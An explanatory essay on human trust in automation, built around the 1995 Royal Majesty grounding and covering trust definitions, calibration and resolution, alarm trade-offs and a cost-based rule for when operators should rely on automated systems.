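# Designing Information for Appropriate Trust in Automation

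## What is an operator who supervises automation asked to judge?

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. It flies aircraft, steers ships and runs industrial plants, usually with a person in charge who must decide when to let it act and when to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that this decision depends largely on trust. People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not, and either can be a mistake. Designers therefore want to know which information about the automation helps people choose well. A shipping accident in 1995 illustrates this choice.

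### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The weather was clear and the sea calm. The officers on the bridge thought they were about 17 miles away, in the traffic lanes that lead ships past the shoals. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took testimony from the crew and examined the ship's recorders. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the ship's drift to a cable.

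The GPS antenna cable, which ran across the roof of the bridge where people could trip over it, had pulled apart at its connector. About 52 minutes after departure, the satellite signal dropped out, returned briefly, and was then lost for good. The receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The estimate left out wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these positions as though they came from satellites, while wind and sea from the east-north-east pushed the ship off course to the west-south-west.

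The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, the letters SOL and DR (no valid satellite solution; dead reckoning) on a screen about three inches high, and an invalid flag on the positions it sent out. None of this reached the officer at the console. The receiver was in the chart room behind him, and the installer had never connected the loud external alarm that it could have triggered. Raytheon's receiver kept sending positions and flagged them as invalid, but STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, had assumed that a GPS receiver without a fix would send blanks or an unchanging position, so its engineers did not program the autopilot to read the flag. The map on the main console looked normal, with the ship on its planned line.

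Nobody noticed for about 33 and a half hours, counting from the first lost signal. The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours is really the length of the whole voyage. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, gives 24 hours, which is too low by either measure.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which was also the map's source, so the chart and the map agreed. Evidently they read the numbers and overlooked the letters SOL and DR, although their testimony indicated that they knew what these meant. An independent radio system, Loran-C, was working throughout. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track, and the NTSB concluded that nobody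 was deliberately cross-checking.

In the last few hours, the crew also had cues that did not come from the GPS. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the lanes, could not confirm it by eye because of the glare, and took it for the right one. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the following buoy. He told the master that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights (radio towers on Nantucket, normally out of sight from the lanes) and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

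The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, faults in the system's design, the second officer's inaction and the owner's failure to train its crew. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the owner, the second officer learned the system by reading the manuals, watching colleagues and using the equipment under their supervision. All of this happened in routine conditions, which gave him plenty of evidence that the system worked. He had probably seen very few malfunctions, so he had almost no evidence of what one looked like.

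### Supervisory control and the four types of automation

STN Atlas's own manual described the officers' job quite accurately. The navigator's role, the company wrote, is that of an "overseer", and a navigator with a faultless system may lose interest in overseeing it. Researchers call this work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for the automation, monitors it and intervenes when needed. In a fuller breakdown, the supervisor plans the task, programs the automation, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes if necessary and learns from the experience. On the Royal Majesty, the planning and programming went well enough, since the navigator had prepared a map with the route and the buoys on it. The monitoring failed, so nobody knew there was a problem to diagnose.

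The operator's monitoring task depends on which part of the work is automated. A common scheme divides automation into four types, following the order in which a person would do the work. Automation can acquire information (the GPS receiver collecting satellite signals), analyse it (the console turning positions into a ship on a map), select a decision (the autopilot working out a course correction) and carry out the action (moving the rudder). The degree of automation can vary within each type. A decision aid can list options, or pick one and act unless the operator vetoes it, or act without asking.

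The types also differ in what an operator can learn about them without relying on them. An officer can compare a GPS position, or a map built from it, with Loran-C and landmarks while still navigating by those. The officer can also assess a recommended course without following it. But an operator can learn how well an automatic controller steers only by letting it steer, and the same limit applies to decision automation that executes its own choices. An operator who has given up on an automatic controller therefore stops receiving the evidence that might change their mind.

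An operator can see an output without being able to tell whether it is right. The GPS coordinates were visible throughout the voyage, but only someone with a second position to compare them with could use them to check the system.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite errors people make with automation: misuse, which is relying on it when they should not, and disuse, which is rejecting it when they should rely on it. Reliance here is the behaviour of letting the automation's output or control stand, whatever the person feels about it.

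The Royal Majesty is a case of misuse. For disuse, Lee and See cite work that Shoshana Zuboff published in 1988. Some operators in paper mills rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. No agency holds an inquiry into that kind of loss, so disuse is probably easier to overlook than misuse, even where it harms a plant every day.

Lee and See add that it is a simplification to speak of engaging or disengaging automation, because automation can combine many modes and people often rely on it by degrees. The officers of the Royal Majesty depended almost entirely on GPS for their position, yet they kept a radar running and lookouts posted. But they were not prepared to trust the radar or the lookouts over the map.

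### Alerts and silence

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. An alerting system has to sort situations into those with a problem and those without. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, each of the four possible outcomes has a name.

| | There is a problem | There is no problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The system alerts** | Hit | False alarm |
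| **The system stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Whoever sets the threshold for an alert trades misses against false alarms. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty had a position-fix alarm, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead-reckoned estimate and sounded when the two differed by more than a set distance. The crew could set that distance anywhere from 10 to 990 metres and had it at 200. At 10 metres the alarm would have sounded constantly, because the receiver was accurate only to within about 100 metres even when everything worked, while at 990 metres it would have missed fairly large errors.

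Parasuraman and Riley argue that designers often set this trade-off without considering how often the problem occurs (the base rate). If the problem is rare, even a sensitive detector can have a low predictive value, meaning that most of its alerts are false.

People turn down alarms they don't want. The crew of the Royal Majesty normally set the ship's depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port, it would have sounded constantly at that setting, so they set it to 0. After the ship ran aground, investigators found the alarm still at 0. At the usual setting, it would have sounded several times before the ship struck, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before.

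Compliance with alerts means that an operator acts because an alerting system signals a problem, while reliance on silence means that the operator takes no action because the system signals none. In principle, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance on silence, so an operator might answer alarms quickly but be unwilling to treat silence as reassurance, or the reverse.

The ship's officers complied readily. The superstructure or tall buildings in port had sometimes blocked the antenna's view of the satellites, which made the map jump about and usually set off the position-fix alarm. The crew called this "chopping". They had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to another mode before acknowledging the alarm, so that the map stayed usable until the GPS recovered.

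These episodes were hits, and a crew that had experienced enough of them could reasonably conclude that bad GPS data sets off an alarm. On the last voyage no alarm sounded. The receiver was now in dead reckoning, the autopilot always computed its own dead-reckoned position, and the receiver and autopilot took heading and speed from the same instruments. The two positions were essentially identical, so no usable setting of the limit would have set off the alarm.

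The NTSB thought the crew's reliance on the alarm might be an example of what Wiener and Curry called a primary/backup inversion in 1980. The SOL and DR on the receiver were the primary sign of trouble and the alarm was a backup, but the crew had come to depend on the alarm alone. An operator can't tell from an alarm's silence whether it has found nothing wrong or was never able to detect the fault.

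### What more automation gains and what it costs

Experiments give some support to the idea that the bridge had too much automation. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined the degree of automation, which rises when automation does more of the work within one type or extends to a later type in the sequence. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automated, ranked the outcomes, and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

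| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The results for workload and situation awareness are less clear. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no difference and two found a gain.

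The harm from automation failing seemed to rise sharply when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work. The proposed explanation is that people who still choose the actions themselves keep track of the system's state. The −0.90 is somewhat uncertain because only two of the six experiments appear to have supplied it. The method also recorded only whether conditions differed significantly, so the correlations show the direction of the effect but give little indication of how much performance an operator loses.

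Most participants were students, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and reported no trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that features of the simulation and its measures limited what the result could show. Laboratory tasks therefore give reasonable support for the finding of worse performance when automation fails, but it is disputed for experts in complex plants. The Royal Majesty case doesn't resolve the dispute, because it is a single voyage and we can't know how its experienced officers would have done on a simpler bridge.

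### Judging a system that nobody can fully inspect

Operators need to check automation to catch failures like the one the second officer missed, and the NTSB clearly expected more checking near the shoals than it found. But an officer who verifies every fix against Loran-C, soundings and landmarks is doing much of the navigation by hand again. To decide how much to check, the operator has to judge whether the automation is doing this task, in these conditions, well enough to leave it alone, and whether they would do better themselves.

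Officers on the Royal Majesty could not have learned from a closer look at the console that the position-fix alarm was useless that night. They would have had to know that two devices took their heading and speed from the same instruments, and that one company's software ignored another company's flag. The NTSB thought the officers were probably unaware of the alarm's limitation. Even STN Atlas's designers had not expected a GPS receiver to send dead-reckoned positions.

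Operators who supervise automation can draw on its past record, a rough idea of how it works, and what the display shows of its present state. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argue that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation.

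## What does it mean to trust a machine?

Each term in Lee and See's 2004 definition narrows what counts as trust. A person can hold an attitude without acting on it. They use "agent" to mean automation or another person that acts in the world on the truster's behalf. This includes an autopilot, which moves the rudder for the officer, but presumably excludes a paper chart.

The mention of goals ties trust to a task. An officer might trust an autopilot to hold a course on the open sea but not to bring the ship into port, so the question "Do you trust the autopilot?" is incomplete unless it names the task. The person must also depend on the automation for that goal. An engineer ashore with nothing at stake in the voyage may have a high opinion of the autopilot but does not trust it in this sense.

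Uncertainty means the person can't be sure the automation will succeed, and vulnerability means they stand to lose something if it fails. The officers of the Royal Majesty faced both. Participants in a laboratory experiment may be uncertain without being very vulnerable, because they might lose only a few points for a bad decision. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about laboratory findings on trust.

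### Rival definitions

Earlier researchers' definitions of trust conflict, but many describe it as an expectation. In 1967, the psychologist Julian Rotter defined it as the expectation that one can rely on another person's word or promise. In 1983, the sociologist Bernard Barber described two expectations: that people will perform their roles competently, and that those with a duty of care will put others' interests above their own.

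The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable. A person who trusts another party accepts being exposed to its actions because they expect it to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition of trust. Other writers went further and defined trust as behaviour, or as the state of vulnerability that the behaviour creates.

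The same person can trust a machine under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose an operator thinks an automatic pump controller is excellent, but runs the pump by hand because setting up the controller takes longer than the job. She trusts the controller if trust is an expectation, but not if it is behaviour. If trust is willingness, the answer depends on what she would do if the set-up were quicker. A designer who took her manual control as a sign of distrust might show her figures on the controller's reliability, when she needs fewer set-up steps.

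Rotter also treated trust as a personality trait, a general expectation that people carry from one situation to the next. Scores on his questionnaire were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between tests taken seven months apart. If trust in automation were mainly a trait, better displays could do little to change it. But a person's general disposition seems to matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as they get to know the particular agent.

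### From belief to action

Lee and See sorted out these definitions using a framework that the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had developed to explain how beliefs lead to behaviour. Beliefs are the information a person has. An attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs that involves feeling as well as judgement. Attitudes shape intentions, which lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

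| Step | An officer with an autopilot | What else has an influence here |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "It has held the planned line on every voyage." | Experience, training, reputation, the display |
| Attitude (trust) | The officer feels that it will keep the ship safe tonight. | The officer's general disposition to trust |
| Intention | The officer decides to leave it steering. | Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk, the effort of engaging it |
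| Behaviour (reliance) | The autopilot steers. | Lack of time, mistakes in setting it up |

Keeping these steps apart matters because reliance can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to trust. An overloaded operator may keep using a controller they distrust because they have no attention to spare for manual control. An operator with high self-confidence (belief in their ability to do the task by hand) may trust a controller but still prefer manual control. Someone under time pressure may intend to engage the automation but fail to do so. A researcher who inferred trust from behaviour would misjudge it in all three cases.

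The drawback of defining trust as an attitude is that nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually have to ask people how much they trust the automation, and the answers are imperfect. How closely those answers track reliance is an empirical question.

### Weighing trust against risk

Research on trust in AI mostly cites two definitions, Lee and See's and that of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen of Sandia National Laboratories argue in *Trust Us* (2024) that the two describe successive steps in the same process. People form an attitude about what will happen if they use the machine, weigh that attitude against the risk they perceive, and arrive at an intention to use the machine or not. *Trust Us* calls the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeps the word "trust" for the intention, so its terms differ from Lee and See's even where the ideas agree.

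"Perceived risk" has an unusual meaning here. It covers everything the person expects to gain or lose without the machine's help. In one of the paper's examples, a driver has left enough time for the usual commute, but an outdated navigation system recommends local roads. The system uses only current traffic data, and those roads may be jammed by the time the driver gets there. Staying on the interstate will most likely get the driver to work slightly early. Taking the local roads could make the driver early or late, though early is a little more likely.

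Two drivers could understand all of this correctly and still choose differently, because one likes the chance of arriving early and the other dreads being late. Their trust in the device, in Lee and See's sense, would be the same. A third driver might also judge the device accurately but follow its advice because they underestimate their own navigation. So a person whose trust is well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do, can still make a poor decision.

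The proposal helps show how the definitions connect, but it is a conceptual model that its paper illustrates with examples and doesn't test. It also treats the decision as binary, although an officer can leave the autopilot steering and still check the position every ten minutes. It groups self-confidence with workload under risk. A designer would want to separate them, since training might correct an operator's view of their own skill but would do less for an operator with too many tasks.

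Wisniewski and colleagues also warn that many questionnaires mix items that measure the attitude of trust, such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?", with items that measure beliefs that may contribute to it, such as "I understand what the algorithm should do." A person could therefore score higher after reading a good explanation without trusting the system any more than before.

### Performance, process and purpose

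Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that trust in automation rests on three kinds of information. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty can illustrate all three.

Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is. The autopilot had steered the ship along its planned route on voyage after voyage.

Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. This autopilot steered by whatever position the GPS receiver sent it and did not read the flag that marked a position as invalid.

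Purpose covers why the automation was built and whether people are using it as the designers intended. STN Atlas had designed this autopilot for receivers that would send blanks or an unchanging position after losing the satellite signals.

An officer who knew only about the autopilot's performance had every reason to trust it. Knowing either of the other facts would have given the officer a reason to check the receiver's own screen occasionally.

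Lee and See found much the same distinctions in research on trust between people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, for instance, studied close relationships in 1985 and described trust as growing from predictability to dependability and then to faith. Zuboff saw a similar progression among workers adapting to new technology.

| | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
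| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |

Integrity and process match less closely than the table suggests. Integrity in a person means sticking to principles that others find acceptable, while process in a machine means having suitable algorithms. Both give a reason to expect consistent behaviour, but an algorithm can be consistent and still be wrong for the conditions.

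Some evidence suggests that people tell the three apart. Lee and Moray asked participants running a simulated pasteurization plant to rate their trust on a separate scale for each. Changes in how well the system performed explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two. Faults had their largest effect on the process ratings. They apparently made people doubt how the system worked, beyond the effect of the lost output.

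People also use one kind of information to guess at another. An operator who sees a controller perform well may infer that its method is sound, and one who knows its purpose may infer how it will perform. Trust tends to decline when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator sees. Trust based on several kinds of information can be quite stable, but it can be volatile when based on only one.

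Muir expected trust in automation to follow the order that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described, with performance first and faith last. But in an experiment she published with Moray in 1996, faith mattered early and predictability came later. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything. Lee and See conclude that these bases of trust are kinds of information rather than stages, and that people rely on whichever is available. This gives designers considerable influence over new users, who may have little except the description to go on.

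### How people take the information in

Lee and See distinguish three routes by which such information affects trust. On the analytic route, a person reasons about the information, for example by estimating how likely the automation is to fail and how serious a failure would be, or by working out that two instruments share a sensor and so can't check each other. This reasoning is a good standard for how much trust is warranted, but people probably don't usually form their trust this way. Studies of expert decision makers find that they rarely calculate or compare all the options.

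People who judge automation analogically rely on the category they put it in, on rules, or on what others say about it. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. Hearsay can outweigh experience. People normally respond to warnings more slowly after a run of false alarms, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found in 1995 that gossip that understated the rate of false alarms could counteract this. Judging by category takes little effort and usually works, but it can fail badly if the category is wrong or conditions are no longer normal.

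In the affective route, a person feels uneasy when something violates their expectations and comfortable when it confirms them, often without being able to say why. Zuboff interviewed an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire. After he began working at a computer, away from the boiler, he said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." The new display may have given him more precise measurements, but he had lost the cues his trust depended on.

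Lee and See think that emotion influences analysis more than analysis influences emotion. An officer who already feels at ease with the console will look for less information and interpret ambiguous signs favourably. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty assumed that an unconfirmed radar target was the right buoy. This would fit their account, although nobody measured how he felt at the time.

Much of the evidence for the affective route comes from outside automation. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave people a gambling task and measured their skin conductance, a physiological sign of emotion. Before healthy participants explicitly recognised which choices were risky, their skin conductance changed ahead of those choices and they began to avoid them. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but did much worse at the task. This is reasonable evidence that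 feelings guide decisions under uncertainty, but it doesn't show how strongly they guide an operator working with a controller.

Brain scans from a cooperation game suggest that feelings towards machines may only partly resemble feelings towards people. Rilling and colleagues (2002) found that one brain region became active after participants cooperated with either a person or a computer, while another became active only after they cooperated with a person.

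### Trusting something that has no intentions

Faith and benevolence concern another person's intentions. An autopilot has no intentions, and Lee and See acknowledge that this is a fundamental difficulty in applying research on trust between people to automation. They answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions. An operator who trusts the automation's purpose therefore trusts that the designers built it to serve goals like the operator's own and intended it for the current use.

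The definition does not depend on this answer, because it requires that the agent will help, and a machine can help without wanting to. The difficulty arises only with purpose. Appealing to the designers' intentions seems right there, but it gives an operator less assurance than it might appear to. Raytheon's invalid flag was sensible, and STN Atlas's assumption about what a receiver would send must have seemed sensible too. An officer could have been right to trust both companies' intentions and still have run aground, because the fault lay in how their products worked together.

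Operators can also form beliefs about a machine's purpose from very little evidence. Lee and See cite a study by Nass and Moon in which people thought that a television set delivering only one kind of content, such as news, provided better content than a general-purpose set. A label describing what a machine is for can apparently raise trust before people have evidence that the machine works well. People may also attribute motives to a machine, especially if it has human characteristics such as speech. A considerate voice reflects the designers' choice of voice, so it is not evidence that the machine's advice is good.

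Trust between people is mutual, unlike trust in machines. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) tested what difference this makes in a simulated pasteurization plant where participants could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate it to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Participants who believed they seemed less trustworthy to others were more likely to delegate to the supposed human. This belief had no such effect on participants who could delegate to the automation, whose decisions were more closely related to trust.

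Trust fell quickly in both groups when the pump was run badly. So people seem to react to poor performance in much the same way whether a person or a machine is responsible, but they have social concerns with a human partner that they don't have with a machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that operators may see themselves as ultimately responsible when they work with automation, but see responsibility as shared when they work with a person.

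### Is trust just folk psychology?

Some researchers doubt that the field of human factors should explain behaviour by states of mind. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that the field was prone to folk models, explanations built from everyday psychological ideas. Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators stop watching automation closely when it seems to work well. They objected that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

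The complaint about labels has some merit. *Complacency*, a page by the consultancy Aerossurance, lists terms that writers have used to define complacency, including boredom, overconfidence, contentment, workload, attention and trust in automation. If complacency can mean any of these, calling an officer complacent explains very little.

The complaint about falsification applies to trust whenever someone infers it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose an investigator says the officers of the Royal Majesty relied on GPS because they trusted it too much. If the only evidence for their trust is their reliance on GPS, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. For the Royal Majesty, that might mean recording which instruments the officers compared and how often.

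In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness against criticism. They argued that a large body of experiments supported all three, and that researchers could distinguish them from performance and measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also rejected the claim that such concepts can't be falsified.

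The reply is fairly convincing about trust, as long as researchers measure trust separately from reliance. Lee and Moray did this in 1994 and found that people's trust in a particular controller was distinct from their self-confidence. The study could have found no such distinction, so it was a real test of the concept. The reply does not justify using trust to explain accidents when nobody questioned the operators.

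The evidence on complacency partly supports both sides. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust automation, which they called a complacency scale. High scorers would be expected to miss more failures, but in one condition, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, they detected 53.4% of the failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. This shows that a prediction about complacency can fail. But Lee and See suggested that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, and said this needed further investigation. Dekker and Hollnagel could cite that explanation as an example of how people can keep the concept whatever the data show.

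Later work on complacency partly addressed the critics' concerns. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave attention a central role in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Attention is easier to study than complacency because an observer can record what an operator looks at and when. They also reported that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome it, which makes complacency sound less like a personal failing.

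The dispute continues. In 2024 de Winter and Eisma cited the 2004 critique in an article on the decline of human factors as a discipline. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, answered that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the critique. As evidence they cited Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies of situation awareness. In 89% of the studies that used objective measures, situation awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46, which would account for roughly a fifth of the variation in performance.

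These figures are good evidence that a concept of this kind can be useful, but they don't show the same for trust. Researchers can test situation awareness objectively by asking operators about the state of the system and checking the answers. An operator's report of their own trust has no correct answer to check it against, so the main test is whether it predicts what the operator does next.

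## When is trust in automation appropriate?

Trust guides how much people rely on automation, so more trust is an improvement only if the automation is capable enough to justify it. Lee and See therefore judge trust by how closely it matches the automation's capability, meaning how well the automation does a given task in given conditions. Human factors researchers have pursued this match since the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). Achieving it can require a designer to lower trust as well as raise it.

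### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis, trust on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Calibration is the match between trust and capability, so a person on the diagonal is well calibrated. A person above the line has overtrust, which can lead to misuse, while a person below it has distrust, which can lead to disuse. "Distrust" is milder here than in everyday speech, since it includes an officer who thinks highly of an autopilot but not quite as highly as it deserves.

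Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of the automation's capability. On the graph, poor resolution appears as a wide range of capability that maps onto a narrow range of trust, so the person's trust hardly changes even when the automation becomes much better or worse. With good resolution, trust covers the same range as capability. People seem to differ in their resolution. Lee and See cite several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' changed relatively little.

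Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function (functional specificity) or to the present moment and conditions (temporal specificity). The officers of the Royal Majesty needed both. Their autopilot steered accurately by the positions it received, but those positions became unreliable early in the voyage. An officer with high functional specificity would have trusted the steering more than the positions, and the receiver's satellite mode more than its dead reckoning. An officer with high temporal specificity would have trusted the positions less once the satellite signal was gone. Temporal specificity can also mean adjusting trust before anything goes wrong, as when an officer trusts the map less in port because tall buildings block the antenna there.

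People may also need to make such distinctions when using a single device. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decision making, gives the example of a system that tells friendly soldiers from enemies. Relying on the answer "friendly" is different from relying on "unknown", because an unknown soldier may not be a friend.

### A rule for when to rely

Whether to rely on automation also depends on the operator's own ability and on the cost of doing the work by hand.

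Suppose the automation gets a task right with probability *a* and the operator gets it right by hand with probability *h*. An error costs *L*, whoever makes it, and manual work costs an additional *c* in time and effort. The average cost of relying is then (1 − *a*)*L* per case, and the average cost of manual work is (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*. Relying is cheaper when

(1 − *a*)*L* < (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*,

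which simplifies to

*a* > *h* − *c*/*L*.

So an operator should accept automation that is slightly less accurate than they are, because it saves them work. The acceptable difference in accuracy, *c*/*L*, shrinks as errors become more serious. If an error would be disastrous, the automation has to be about as accurate as the operator.

Suppose an operator is right 90% of the time, an error costs 100, and manual work costs 5. The threshold for relying on the automation is then 0.90 − 5/100, or 0.85. The automation is right 95% of the time in normal conditions, which make up 80% of cases, and 60% of the time in difficult conditions.

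| Policy | Cost in normal conditions | Cost in difficult conditions | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely | 5 | 40 | 12 |
| Never rely | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Rely only in normal conditions | 5 | 15 | 7 |

Over all cases, the automation is right 88% of the time (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60). That is above the threshold, so an operator who knew only the average would be correct to rely on it every time, at a cost of 12. This operator's trust matches the automation's average capability exactly, but the cost is 5 higher than it would be if trust changed with the conditions.

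The four operators in the table below illustrate how calibration and resolution affect the decision. Each operator's estimate of the probability that the automation is right represents their trust.

| Estimate in normal conditions | Estimate in difficult conditions | Average estimate | When the operator relies | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | Normal conditions | 7 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Always | 12 |
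| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.96 | Normal conditions | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.73 | Never | 15 |

The third operator overtrusts the automation in both conditions, and badly in the difficult one, yet makes the same decisions as the first because their estimates happen to fall on the correct sides of 0.85. The fourth operator has good resolution, since the two estimates differ by as much as the true figures do, but both are too low, so this operator never relies on the automation. Trust can therefore be inaccurate without doing harm, as long as it falls on the same side of the threshold as the automation's capability.

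### The case against maximal trust

Designers who only try to raise trust can make outcomes worse. Suppose a company adds a reassuring display that persuades every operator to rely on the automation all the time. Operators who had never used the automation would now lose 12 per case instead of 15, but those who had relied on it only in normal conditions would lose 12 instead of 7. The display would still look successful in a trial with mostly sceptical participants.

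High trust isn't a fault in itself. Lee and See cite research on trust between people in which highly trusting people were no more gullible than others. In another study, highly trusting people were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. These findings suggest that a person can be both trusting and discerning, though they may not carry over to trust in machines.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this comparison to people who receive recommendations from an AI system. Its baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person. Its benchmark is the result an ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two case by case, using all the information available. In the example, the baseline is a cost of 12 and the benchmark a cost of 7, so an operator could gain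 at most 5 by telling the cases apart.

Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The operator who always relies on the AI has only reliance loss. An operator who relies on it in 80% of cases, the right proportion, but picks them at random has an average cost of 12.6, slightly worse than relying every time. This operator's whole shortfall of 5.6 is discrimination loss. Telling them to change how much they trust the automation would not help them pick the right cases.

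The analogy with supervisory control is imperfect. Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and they assume the person has already formed an answer. An officer watching an autopilot usually has no independent estimate of position to compare with the one on the map.

Their framework also corrects the common practice of judging reliance by its results. Many studies of AI advice call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. By that standard, the operator who relies only in normal conditions is over-reliant in 5% of those cases, although no other policy in the example would do better. Guo and colleagues point out that this definition can lead to contradictions. In some experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But most of their losses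 came from accepting its wrong recommendations, so by the usual definition they had followed it too much.

### What the example assumes

The operator in the example recognises difficult conditions perfectly and at no cost, but real operators make mistakes. Overlooking a difficult case adds 25 to its cost (40 instead of 15), while taking over needlessly in a normal case adds 10. An operator who overlooked 30% of the difficult cases and took over in 10% of the normal ones would have an average cost of 9.3. This is worse than the 7 achieved with perfect recognition but clearly better than 12, so even crude recognition is useful.

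The operator is also equally accurate in all conditions, which is often unrealistic, since fog or a damaged sensor can hamper people too. If the operator's accuracy in difficult conditions also fell to 60%, the threshold there would drop to 0.55. Manual work would cost 45 and relying would cost 40, so the best policy would be to rely every time, even though the automation had not improved. *Explain To Decide* says that total reliance may be beneficial if automation far outperforms people.

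This example treats all errors as equally bad, which would not suit a fire alarm, where missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. It also assumes that the operator wants only to minimize average loss, whereas many people would accept a higher average loss to avoid a rare disaster. Finally, it assumes that relying on automation in one case does not affect later cases. The experiments on the degree of automation suggest that operators who rely on it for long periods may get worse at taking over, so a policy that minimizes loss today could lower *h* later.

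The rule is therefore a standard for judging decisions under stated conditions. Few operators could work out the numbers on the job, but a designer can use them to identify which information would change a decision. In this example, a signal that conditions had become difficult would be worth up to 5 per case. A more precise figure for average reliability would add no value, because the operator would do the same thing whether it was 87% or 89%.

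### Trust and capability have no common unit

The diagonal on Lee and See's graph marks where trust equals capability, but it isn't obvious what "equal" means. Researchers can measure capability as a percentage of correct answers, but they usually measure trust as a rating on a questionnaire, and a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with 88% accuracy.

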